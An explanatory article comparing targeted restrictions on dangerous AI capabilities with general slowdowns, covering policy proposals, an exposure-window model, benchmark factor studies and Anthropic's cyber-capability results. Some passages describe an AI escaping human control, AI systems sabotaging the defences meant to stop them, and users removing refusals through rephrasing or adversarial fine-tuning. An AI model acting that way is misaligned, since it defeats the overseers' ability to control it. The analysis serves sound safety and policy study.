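# Restricting specific dangerous AI capabilities or slowing AI as a whole

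## Slowing one capability and slowing them all

Companies and governments that want more time before artificial intelligence (AI) becomes dangerous can seek it in two ways. A *targeted restriction* delays or withholds one dangerous capability, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into computer networks, and leaves other progress alone. A *general slowdown* holds back progress on all capabilities, for example by capping the computation a developer may use to train a model. Both ideas predate modern AI, and both now figure in policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, includes both among five proposed principles for legislation. One principle is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, and another is pacing the frontier of AI as a whole.

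### A case of each

Anthropic provided a recent example of a general slowdown. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to projects that include alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. The delay postpones all the improvements the next model would have brought, whether in medicine, biology or hacking.

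Amodei called a six-week pause very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He thinks a full stop is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing down so that risk prevention has time to keep up. After a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face, Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, similarly said that society may need time to "harden" around new levels of capability, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Although the breach involved one dangerous skill, Altman suggested pacing all of AI development.

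The economics paper *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) formally models how fast to scale up a technology of uncertain danger. It separates learning whether the technology is harmful from repairing the harm. In an extension of the model, a bad technology turns good at a rate that depends on its scale and on time, and that never rises as the scale grows. Harm is therefore no easier to repair at large scale, and may be harder, so waiting while the technology is still small has a value of its own.

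The clearest example of a targeted restriction comes from outside AI. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the 1995 United Nations protocol on blinding laser weapons, in force since 1998. It bans its parties from using laser weapons designed to blind people, but doesn't restrict surgical or surveying lasers. The Red Cross welcomed it as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before its use in battle. The protocol has held up fairly well, but few armies seem to have wanted the weapon, which made it easier to keep. Weapon makers have meanwhile developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly get around the ban.

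The nearest counterpart in AI is data filtering, in which a developer removes text on a dangerous subject, such as enhancing viruses, before training begins. But while a blinding laser is a separate device, a language model's skill in virology is stored in the same parameters as its other skills, and it is far from obvious that anyone can hold back only that skill.

### How training produces capabilities

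Those numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and a large model has many billions of them. In *pretraining* the model works through an enormous body of text and predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. After each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token which really came next would have received a higher probability. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the predictions go. For a text of *N* tokens it is

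L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. Lower is better. *Perplexity* is the same measure on another scale, e^L. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens, and its loss is ln 8, or roughly 2.08. Because the loss averages over all kinds of text, a fall in it gives no hint of which subject improved. This makes it a natural yardstick for a general limit and a poor one for a targeted restriction, unless someone computes it on texts about a single subject.

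After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. A scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose the tasks, so they influence which skills improve more directly than in pretraining, although skill at one kind of task often carries over to others.

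*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications of decimal numbers). A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Better algorithms and data produce better results from the same number of operations. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the operations, 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training with that method counts as 1.8 × 10²⁵. A cap on training compute does not directly limit such gains.

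So far, AI capabilities have tended to rise together. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observes that within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. We would expect this pattern if scale improves every capability at once, but it is weak evidence that capabilities are inseparable, because developers were trying to improve all of them. The relevant property is *separability*, the degree to which developers can hold back one capability without holding back others, and keep it back as general ability grows.

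### Can, tends to, may

A *capability* is what a model can do when someone tries hard to elicit it. This differs from what the model tends to do in ordinary use, and from what its developer or the law permits people to do with it. Suppose a model contains good instructions for culturing a dangerous bacterium. If its developer trains it to refuse such requests, that changes the model's tendency, but a user who finds a phrasing that gets past the refusal can still obtain the instructions. If the developer instead accepts only vetted laboratories as customers, that changes who has permission to use the model, but not what the model can do. A model lacks the capability only if it never acquired the knowledge or has really lost it, and even then a user might supply the missing text along with the question.

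For a model that runs on its developer's own computers, it may be enough to restrict what the model tends to do and who has permission to use it. Amodei's claim that the danger of misuse depends on the safeguards developers install, and on how they test them, is most convincing there. It is much less convincing for an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes its parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or retrain it without being vetted. Anyone with the weights can remove the model's refusals by *adversarial fine-tuning*, which is further training to restore what the developer removed.

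### Delaying creation and delaying spread

A measure can delay when a capability first exists or when many people have it. Anthropic's delay is of the first kind, and Rojas notes that it leaves the availability of the company's current models unchanged. A developer that finishes a powerful model but keeps it in house delays its spread. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), thought the distinction was urgent for nanotechnology. He wanted defences in place before offensive capabilities reached many independent powers, because it is extremely hard to stop a technology from spreading further once many parties share it.

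Sandberg's survey of past attempts to restrict technologies suggests whether slowing one AI capability or slowing them all would be easier. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. Training a frontier model looks easier to restrict because of the infrastructure it needs. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out in an essay on "capability restraint" that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing hardware from a very specific supply chain, which gives those who want to restrain it leverage. A finished set of weights, however, is only a file, like the encryption software whose spread the United States tried to limit in the 1990s, largely without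 success because code is so easy to pass on. Demand for AI is immense in either case, which makes every kind of restraint harder.

A monopoly on physical equipment can slow the spread of a technology for a long time. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) cites ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States pressed the company in 2018 to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and he guesses that doing so might take well over a decade. Secrecy works for less time. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that attempts to separate classified from open science succeed for perhaps half a decade. He meant this figure to be discouraging, but five years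 would be a long time in a field where rivals are months apart.

### Where restraint can act

The earliest point at which developers can restrict capabilities is the training data. Filtering is targeted, since someone has to choose which subject to remove, and it limits what the model is able to do. A developer could also train on less text of every kind, which would be a general measure, but an odd choice because compute is much easier to count.

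Restrictions on training can be general or targeted. Capping training compute or delaying the start of training is general. Leaving certain tasks out of reinforcement learning, such as breaking into practice networks, is targeted. A rule against using AI systems to run AI research is also targeted in form, but it might slow all capabilities, because the research it holds back would have improved models generally.

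Once a model exists, developers can target a particular capability by trying to remove the relevant knowledge from the model's weights, which is called unlearning, or by training the model to refuse certain requests. Unlearning is meant to remove the capability itself, while refusal training is meant to make the model less likely to use it, but it can be hard to tell from outside which a developer has achieved. Developers can also limit the spread of all the model's capabilities by not releasing it, which keeps its harmless uses from outsiders along with the harmful ones.

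Restricting access allows finer choices. A company can block only questions about pathogens, or reserve its strongest hacking tools for defenders whose identity it has checked. It can also limit the whole model to a few customers. These measures depend on the company keeping the weights to itself, so they can't restrict a model that someone has published or stolen.

The last point lies outside AI. Someone with an AI-written design for a virus still needs physical DNA, and many people would order it from a synthesis company. Sandberg recommends better screening of those orders, beyond comparing them with lists of known pathogens, and similar work on benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. This targeted measure makes biological misuse harder, including misuse that involves no AI, without making any model less capable. Offensive cyber skill has no comparable physical bottleneck,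 since the attack consists entirely of software.

Some proposals fit neither approach neatly. Carlsmith discusses a 2025 proposal by Anthony Aguirre to give up on systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build narrower "tool AI" instead. This would restrict a combination of properties rather than a single skill. Carlsmith guesses that the trade-offs of such strategies will be more severe than their proponents hope, but he also warns against treating AI capability as a single quantity that can only be halted or allowed to grow.

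### Differential technological development

The theory behind targeting specific technologies long predates today's AI models. Bostrom's 2002 paper starts from the premise that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that people will evade a ban if the technology needs neither rare materials nor large plants. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological warfare agents. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

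*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a principle that research funders and regulators should change the relative timing of technologies so that some reduce the risks of others. It distinguishes safety technologies, which modify the risky technology itself, from defensive technologies, which protect against it without changing it, and substitutes, which deliver the same benefit with less risk. Clean energy, for example, is a substitute for fossil fuel. New encryption is a defensive technology, which Google, the American National Security Agency and others are hurrying to put in place before quantum computers can break the current kind. The principle works only if someone can foresee which technologies raise risk and can also shift their timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. *Risk-sensitive innovation*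 (2024), a later version of the paper, renames the principle and refers to delaying "or halting" risky technologies.

Nielsen's greatest doubt is whether people can predict how a technology will be used. A missile shield looks defensive, yet it may tempt its owner to strike first. Even a vaccine can help an attacker, who could immunise his own side. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up, since it could help against other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) instead lists advanced AI among the technologies to delay, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. On that view, slowing all of AI is itself a targeted restriction on one area of technology. Sandberg adds that selectively speeding up or slowing technologies works poorly for general-purpose ones, because their effects are mixed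 and hard to predict. This is a serious problem for sorting the capabilities of a single model, since many are *dual-use*, meaning useful for both protection and harm.

Delaying a technology may matter even if it will eventually arrive, because the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, and people may still be able to influence that order. Bostrom (2009) makes this point about order in *The Future of Humanity* when discussing the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research and development effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

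Von Neumann held that technologies are so intertwined that nobody could suppress one objectionable kind for long without ending technological progress altogether. Nielsen is more hopeful about partial measures, which he compares to the locks on a house, but his own example gives little support to restricting only specific capabilities. He thinks public opposition probably did stop or delay certain kinds of nuclear technology, and that it did so by slowing the whole field.

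Experiments can partly settle whether AI's useful and dangerous capabilities are as intertwined as von Neumann supposed, by testing whether developers can hold back a dangerous capability while general ability grows. If they can, the next question is whether doing so keeps more of AI's benefits than a general limit would. It seems likely to, since it leaves most of the technology alone, but the same knowledge may help one person build a weapon and another build the defence against it.

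## How each kind of slowing changes which technology arrives first

Delaying a dangerous capability protects people mainly by allowing time to put a defence in place. The *exposure window* is the time from when people who would misuse the capability get it until the defence is in place. If the defence comes first, the window is zero. A measure that delays both the capability and the defence by a year doesn't shorten the window.

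For example, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that the American government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption in December 2026, after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Suitable algorithms already exist, so most of the remaining work is finding and replacing the old ones in a vast number of programs and devices. More capable AI would speed up only part of that work.

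Other defences depend more on AI. A tool that finds software flaws before attackers do may need a better model than anyone has today, and people would still have to write the patches, test them and persuade hospitals to install them. Work on a defence can include both AI progress and institutional work, such as funding, manufacturing, installation and legislation. A general slowdown slows only the AI progress.

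### An illustration

This example uses invented figures to show the mechanism. Suppose that, at today's pace, people who would misuse a dangerous capability get it in month 12. The defence against it needs 12 months of AI progress and then 12 months of institutional work, so it is ready in month 24, and people are exposed for 12 months.

| Case | Danger arrives (month) | Defence ready (month) | Exposure (months) |
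|---|---|---|---|
| No slowing | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| All AI progress at half speed | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| Half speed; defence needs 24 months of institutional work only | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Half speed; defence needs 24 months of AI progress only | 24 | 48 | 24 |
| Targeted delay of 12 months | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Targeted delay, which rivals cut to 6 months | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| Targeted delay of 12 months that also holds up the defence by 6 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
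| Targeted delay with both of these flaws | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| Targeted delay, but the danger comes from general ability itself | 12 | 24 | 12 |

Halving the speed of all AI progress delays both the danger and the defence by a year, so the exposure between them stays at 12 months. If the defence needed only institutional work, halving the speed would reduce the exposure from 12 months to zero, whereas if it needed only AI progress, the exposure would double from 12 months to 24.

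A short formula covers these cases. Let the danger need D months of AI progress at the normal pace, and let the defence need A months of AI progress followed by I months of institutional work. If every month of AI progress now takes k months, then

exposure = (kA + I) − kD = I − k(D − A),

or zero if the result is negative. A general slowdown therefore shortens the window only when the defence needs less AI progress than the danger does. For a targeted restriction, let d be the delay that remains once rivals have done their worst, and s the delay that the restriction causes to the defence:

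exposure = (A + I + s) − (D + d).

The restriction helps only if d is greater than s. In the case with both flaws, d and s are both 6 months, so the restriction provides no gain.

The timing of a slowdown matters too. Suppose the defence needs 11 months of AI progress instead of 12, followed by the same 12 months of institutional work. If AI moves at half speed throughout, the danger arrives in month 24 and the defence in month 34, leaving 10 months of exposure. If AI stops completely from month 11 to month 23, the danger still arrives in month 24, but the institutional work continues during the stop and the defence is ready in month 23, so there is no exposure. The stop works because it comes after AI is good enough to build the defence and before it is good enough to do the damage. Picking that moment in practice would be very hard, and for some dangers it may not exist.

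The arithmetic leaves out who holds a capability. A year in which three governments hold it is very different from a year in which anyone with a laptop does, but both count as 12 months. The arithmetic also assumes that institutions work at a steady pace, when AI might speed up their work and a scare might speed it up even more.

The last row of the table concerns an AI system that escapes human control because it plans, persuades and writes software better than the people overseeing it. It has no single skill that a developer could leave out, and even a perfect restriction on pathogen design would not delay it. A general slowdown would, but whether the delay helps depends on the defence, which here is mostly research on making AI safe. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, discusses restraint alongside two other things a society needs: progress in building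 capable systems safely, and the ability to track and forecast how risky development is. If neither improves during a slowdown, people will be no better prepared when the danger arrives.

### What targeting assumes

The argument for restricting particular capabilities needs four premises.

1. Someone can name the danger before it arrives.
2. The dangerous capability is separable from the ones worth keeping.
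3. The restriction holds across all the developers who could build the capability.
4. Protective uses survive the restriction.

The obvious objection to relying on a list of named dangers is that it will be incomplete. Mowshowitz argues that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered, and that it is a mistake to assume AI systems will do only what is on some list. A listed danger can also turn out larger or arrive sooner than expected. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American thermonuclear test whose designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Anthropic "stumbled upon" the hacking ability of its model Mythos and a month later announced a project to head off a cybersecurity crisis. Hacking had been on most lists of AI dangers for years, but the lists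 gave little warning of when AI would become good at it. An incomplete list can still be worth acting on if the dangers on it account for much of the risk.

The premise that dangerous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge is the easiest to test by experiment. Von Neumann argued that the two are too intertwined to separate. His objection seems more worrying for hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill, than for the details of enhancing a virus, which few people need.

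A restriction on a specific capability can fail if even one developer ignores it. If that developer publishes the weights of a model with the capability, the delay ends for everyone, and the restriction will have kept the capability only from customers of the companies that complied. A general slowdown has the same weakness, probably in a worse form, because a company that ignores it gets a better product in every market, whereas a company that ignores a restriction on pathogen design gains very little commercially. Hacking is again harder to restrict, because security firms and armed forces will pay for it.

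Protective uses are at risk because defenders often need the same knowledge as attackers. A model that has no information about how viruses evade the immune system will be of limited help in designing a vaccine. Reserving the full capability for vetted defenders reduces s in the formula, but the delay then lasts only until someone steals the weights or gets past the vetting.

These premises can be partly true. If rivals cut a 12-month delay to 6 months, the remaining 6 months still help, provided the restriction delays defenders by less than that.

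### What a general slowdown assumes

The argument for slowing everything needs only three premises.

1. The dangers are many, or unknown.
2. They rise with general ability.
3. Time itself is useful.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, propose an international agreement on this basis. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. People could still use today's safe applications. The plan does not depend on predicting whether the first disaster would come from a virus, a cyberattack or a system beyond human control.

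But a general slowdown also postpones medicines and defences that nobody has thought of yet, and there is no obvious reason to count only the unknown harms. If two or three dangers that people can already name make up most of the risk, a narrower measure might give the same protection while delaying less progress. This objection is weakest for loss of control, because the harm could be permanent, while a postponed benefit usually still arrives later.

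It is broadly plausible that dangers rise with general ability, but defences rise with it too. In the illustration, the slowdown doubled the exposure when the defence consisted purely of AI progress. Some dangers may also depend less on general ability than on specialised data, as with a model trained only on virus genomes. A limit on the largest general models may then slow the defenders without restricting the dangerous model.

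The extra time from a slowdown helps only if people use it to prepare. Suppose a defence takes 24 months of institutional work, and institutions start only when they see the danger arrive. At the normal pace, the danger arrives in month 12 and the defence in month 36. At half speed, they arrive in months 24 and 48. The exposure lasts 24 months either way, because institutions did nothing with the extra 12 months. A limit may also let unused hardware and algorithms build up, allowing a fast jump when it ends that would cancel some of the time gained.

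Supporters of slowing also disagree about how much time would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he thinks an international deal is likely to be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving computing power from research on better models to safety research and customers. They estimate that this would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to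 use it to set up a more lasting policy.

Their plan also shows how a slowdown could increase the effort going into defence, which the formula assumes stays the same. If computing power moves from building better models to safety research, the defence may speed up while the danger slows down. A general slowdown can then shorten the window even when the defence needs as much AI progress as the danger does.

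### Defensive acceleration and an emergency brake

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants both to choose among technologies and to have a way to slow all of AI. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) begins with the good technology has done. Life expectancy rose so much over the past century that even the world wars look like dips in the curve, and he says even a decade of delay would forgo enormous benefits. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead it in the right direction. Around that time he polled his followers on what to do with a technology too dangerous for everyone to have. To his surprise, they overwhelmingly preferred delaying it by ten years to giving anyone a monopoly on it, whichever monopolist he proposed.

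He calls his programme *d/acc*, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that protect people without handing more power to a central authority. He includes physical, biological, digital and informational defences, such as air filtering, vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions, and software with mathematical proofs of its security.

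Speeding up defensive technology is similar to targeted restriction, but it brings the defence forward instead of delaying the danger. In the illustration, finishing the defence 12 months sooner closes the window just as delaying the danger by 12 months does. Speeding up defence also avoids two of the premises that targeting needs. Nobody has to separate a dangerous skill from a useful one inside a model, and rivals don't have to agree to anything, since clean indoor air protects people from a virus whoever designed it. Somebody still has to guess roughly what the danger will be. The work also has to go fast enough, and Buterin came to doubt that it would.

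In *d/acc* (2025), written about a year later, he says the best criticism came from people working on AI safety. They told him that building defences might be enough with fifty years to prepare, but that with perhaps three years until AI matches people and three more until superintelligence, somebody must also "slow down the bad". His first answer is legal liability, including an unusual proposal to hold the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and causes a catastrophe. Hospitals and power companies would then have a reason to secure their computers now, which in the illustration means starting the institutional work before the danger arrives.

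If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would put a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices. The hardware would run only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies could not keep one data centre running without keeping them all running. He wants this all-or-nothing design because he thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and ordinary regulation tends to exempt them.

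Most of the time the brake would barely affect developers. Basu reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* that when the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large data centres in December 2025, Buterin replied that it would be better to build such a pause button than to slow AI immediately. The pause button resembles the well-timed stop in the illustration more than the steady half speed. Buterin also expects people to work much harder in an emergency. A year in "wartime mode", he writes, can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. If he is even partly right, a late pause is worth far more than an early one of the same length. But a late pause works only if someone recognises the critical moment, three international bodies agree to withhold their signatures, and manufacturers have fitted the chips years earlier.

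He doesn't think either liability or the brake can last. He estimates that what is possible on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years, and requiring weekly signatures would not control laptops. He also regards permanent slowing as unstable, because whoever cheats most gets ahead. The general slowdown therefore has a specific purpose, which many proposals for a pause lack. It is meant to give people time to get defences ready before ordinary hardware catches up.

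In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin rejects another plan for gaining time, defended by the writer Scott Alexander, in which safety-minded companies race ahead, pause just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin objects that this is in practice the same as racing for dominance, since each side believes it is the good one. The plan also gives up time early, when everybody could use it to prepare, in exchange for a later lead that only the winner controls. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he would rather spread defensive AI tools widely, and he sympathizes with developers of open-weight models. That sympathy is hard to reconcile with targeted restrictions, because publishing weights gives attackers the capability on the same day as defenders, and attackers may need less institutional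 work before they can use it.

Critics of Buterin's programme have focused on the danger from general ability itself. One commenter in the online discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* points out that if the AI systems building the defences are also the threat, they could fail to build the ones that would stop them, or build them badly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, adds that he would share Buterin's confidence if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones. The objection is much weaker for defences that people can check for themselves, such as an air filter or a computer-checked proof, and for those they finish before AI is that capable. For the rest, Buterin's plan depends on the brake, which slows the dangerous systems themselves but gives people only a few years to learn how to make them safe.

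## Whether a dangerous skill can be held back while general ability grows

The harder part of separating a dangerous capability from general ability is keeping it restricted as general ability grows. A restriction that works on this year's model but fails on next year's delays the capability by a year at most.

Test scores alone don't show how long a restriction delays a dangerous skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary models can do some dangerous task once they reach 150 on a scale of general ability, while restricted models must reach 156. If AI improves by one point a month, the restriction delays the skill by six months. At three points a month, the delay is only two months. This delay is d in the exposure formula, before rivals shorten it. It shrinks whenever general progress speeds up, so a general slowdown would make a targeted restriction last longer. The delay is permanent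 only if restricted models never learn the task, however able they become.

### Rare knowledge and general skill

Some dangerous capabilities, such as enhancing a virus, depend mainly on rare knowledge. A model without that knowledge can still translate French or do a company's accounts.

Offensive cyber skill depends mostly on general skill. To break into a program, an attacker has to read unfamiliar code, find mistakes in it, and keep trying when the first ideas fail. Training a model to repair software also trains nearly all of these abilities.

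A rough test of which kind a capability is would be whether training on something else improves it. More practice at fixing bugs should make a model better at hacking, but it shouldn't teach the model which mutations matter in which viruses. Missing knowledge is probably a weaker barrier for a more capable model, though, because one that reasons well enough might work some of it out from ordinary textbooks.

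Dangerous skills within a single field can depend on different abilities. Anthropic asks whether a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and separately whether it could replace the rare specialists who might design a new one. Making a known weapon depends heavily on finding the right information, whereas designing a new one also takes research judgement. Two models with nearly the same general ability can differ a good deal in the second skill. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of its cheaper models, scored 167.93 on the company's index of general capability, just below the 169.12 of Claude Opus 5.5, but puts Sonnet 5.5 well below Opus 5.5 in the abilities needed to develop new weapons. The company also found that Sonnet 5.5 struggled with long, open-ended research.

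### What benchmark scores have in common

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this idea to AI, treating benchmarks (the standard tests of AI models) as the mental tests and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as the test-takers.

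The usual method is *principal component analysis*. It gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores:

component score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + wₙzᵢₙ

Here zᵢⱼ is the model's score on benchmark j, measured from the average, and the squared weights sum to 1. The method chooses the weights that spread the models' totals as widely as possible. Statisticians call the resulting total the first component, and it preserves more information about all the scores than any other single number. With 20 unrelated benchmarks of equal spread, it would capture about a twentieth of the variation, plus a little by chance.

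*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that a single general-capability factor accounts for about half the variation in real models' benchmark scores. Every benchmark has a positive weight in this factor. The benchmarks that count most, which include science questions, competition mathematics and programming, have similar weights, from 0.19 to 0.30. A model that is good at one of these is usually good at the rest.

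Epoch AI also compared pairs of benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) that a few common factors account for most of the differences among language models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues used a common factor to argue that many supposed safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this conflict partly to the choice of tests, which were not diverse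 enough to settle the matter.

This evidence does not show that capabilities are inseparable. Pupils with more years of schooling do better at both algebra and French, so marks in the two subjects correlate strongly across a whole school, though less strongly among pupils of the same age. The school could still drop French without harming anyone's algebra.

AI models differ in "schooling" too. Newer ones have usually had more computation and better data in every subject, so any two benchmarks that cover both old and new models will rank them in much the same order. Epoch AI warns that this inflates its correlations. One of its benchmarks includes scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank the 2025 model above the 2019 one. Before looking for components, Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made abilities look more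 closely tied than they are.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, and a developer can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and each takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want every ability. A targeted restriction would be hopeless in the deep world but easy in the contingent one, where the developer would only have to skip some of the work.

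The second component, which is much smaller than the first, gives a little evidence for the contingent world. It contrasts tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through many steps with tests of vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it and several OpenAI models lowest, which is why the title includes "Claudiness". This fits Anthropic's known emphasis on models that write software on their own, and suggests that working on one ability didn't automatically bring the others to the same level. But the second component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't put much weight on it.

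Whether a skill can be held back may also depend on the skill. None of the benchmarks with the largest weights in the first component tests hacking or dangerous biology, so the common factor offers little direct evidence about either. A correlation among past models also predicts the next model only if its developer builds it in the usual way. A targeted restriction changes how the model is built, so the best evidence comes from developers who have made such a change.

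### Reducing hacking skill in Opus 4.7

Anthropic has tried to hold back offensive cyber skill in several successive models. It sells its Opus models to the general public but reserves its Mythos models, which were its most capable at hacking for most of 2026, for vetted users. Since version 5, it has also offered the same underlying model to the public under the name Fable, with safeguards that block dangerous requests.

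The first attempt was Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released a week after announcing that it would limit access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that during training it had experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* summarises the system card, the technical report released with the model, as showing cyber skill similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, rose from 53.4% to 64.3%.

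Programming improved a lot with no clear gain in hacking, which is what we'd expect if the two skills were separable. But this compares only two versions, and without a copy of Opus 4.7 trained in the usual way, it is hard to say how much the deliberate effort to hold back hacking contributed.

Comparisons with other models are inconclusive. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored lower than Opus 4.7 on the programming test, at 57.7%, so Opus 4.7 should have been better at hacking if that skill depended only on programming ability. Opus 4.7 did slightly worse on the expert tasks of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, scoring 48.6% against GPT-5.4's 52.4%, according to the news site gentic.news. But it did better on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, scoring 73.1% against 66.3%, according to the personal website jcmunera.

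According to the same website, the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, which scored 83.1% on CyberGym, is intentional. Some of the gap would probably have existed anyway, because Mythos Preview was also more capable in other respects. On one set of tests, Anthropic scored it at 158.3 on its index of general capability and Opus 4.7 at 154.1.

### Leaving out cyber training

Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld training focused on cyber tasks from its next models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the second of which was released in July 2026. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train the model on cybersecurity and attributes any cyber skill the model shows to general improvement.

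The same document compares both models with Mythos 5. An attacker needs to find a flaw in a program and then build an *exploit*, a working attack that makes use of the flaw. Four of the tests cover these stages in different ways:

- *OSS-Fuzz* gives a model one of about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. With no hint of where a flaw might be, it has to find one and then try to exploit it.
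- *Firefox 147* supplies flaws from an old version of the web browser, which its makers have since repaired, and asks for a working exploit. Some of the browser's usual protections are absent.
- *ExploitBench* uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. It records how many of 16 steps towards full control the model completes.
- *CyScenarioBench*, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a long operation against a simulated organisation. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

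Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these tests, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what customers may do with them. The last column of the table shows what share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 the untrained Opus 5 closed.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Distance covered by Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
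| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
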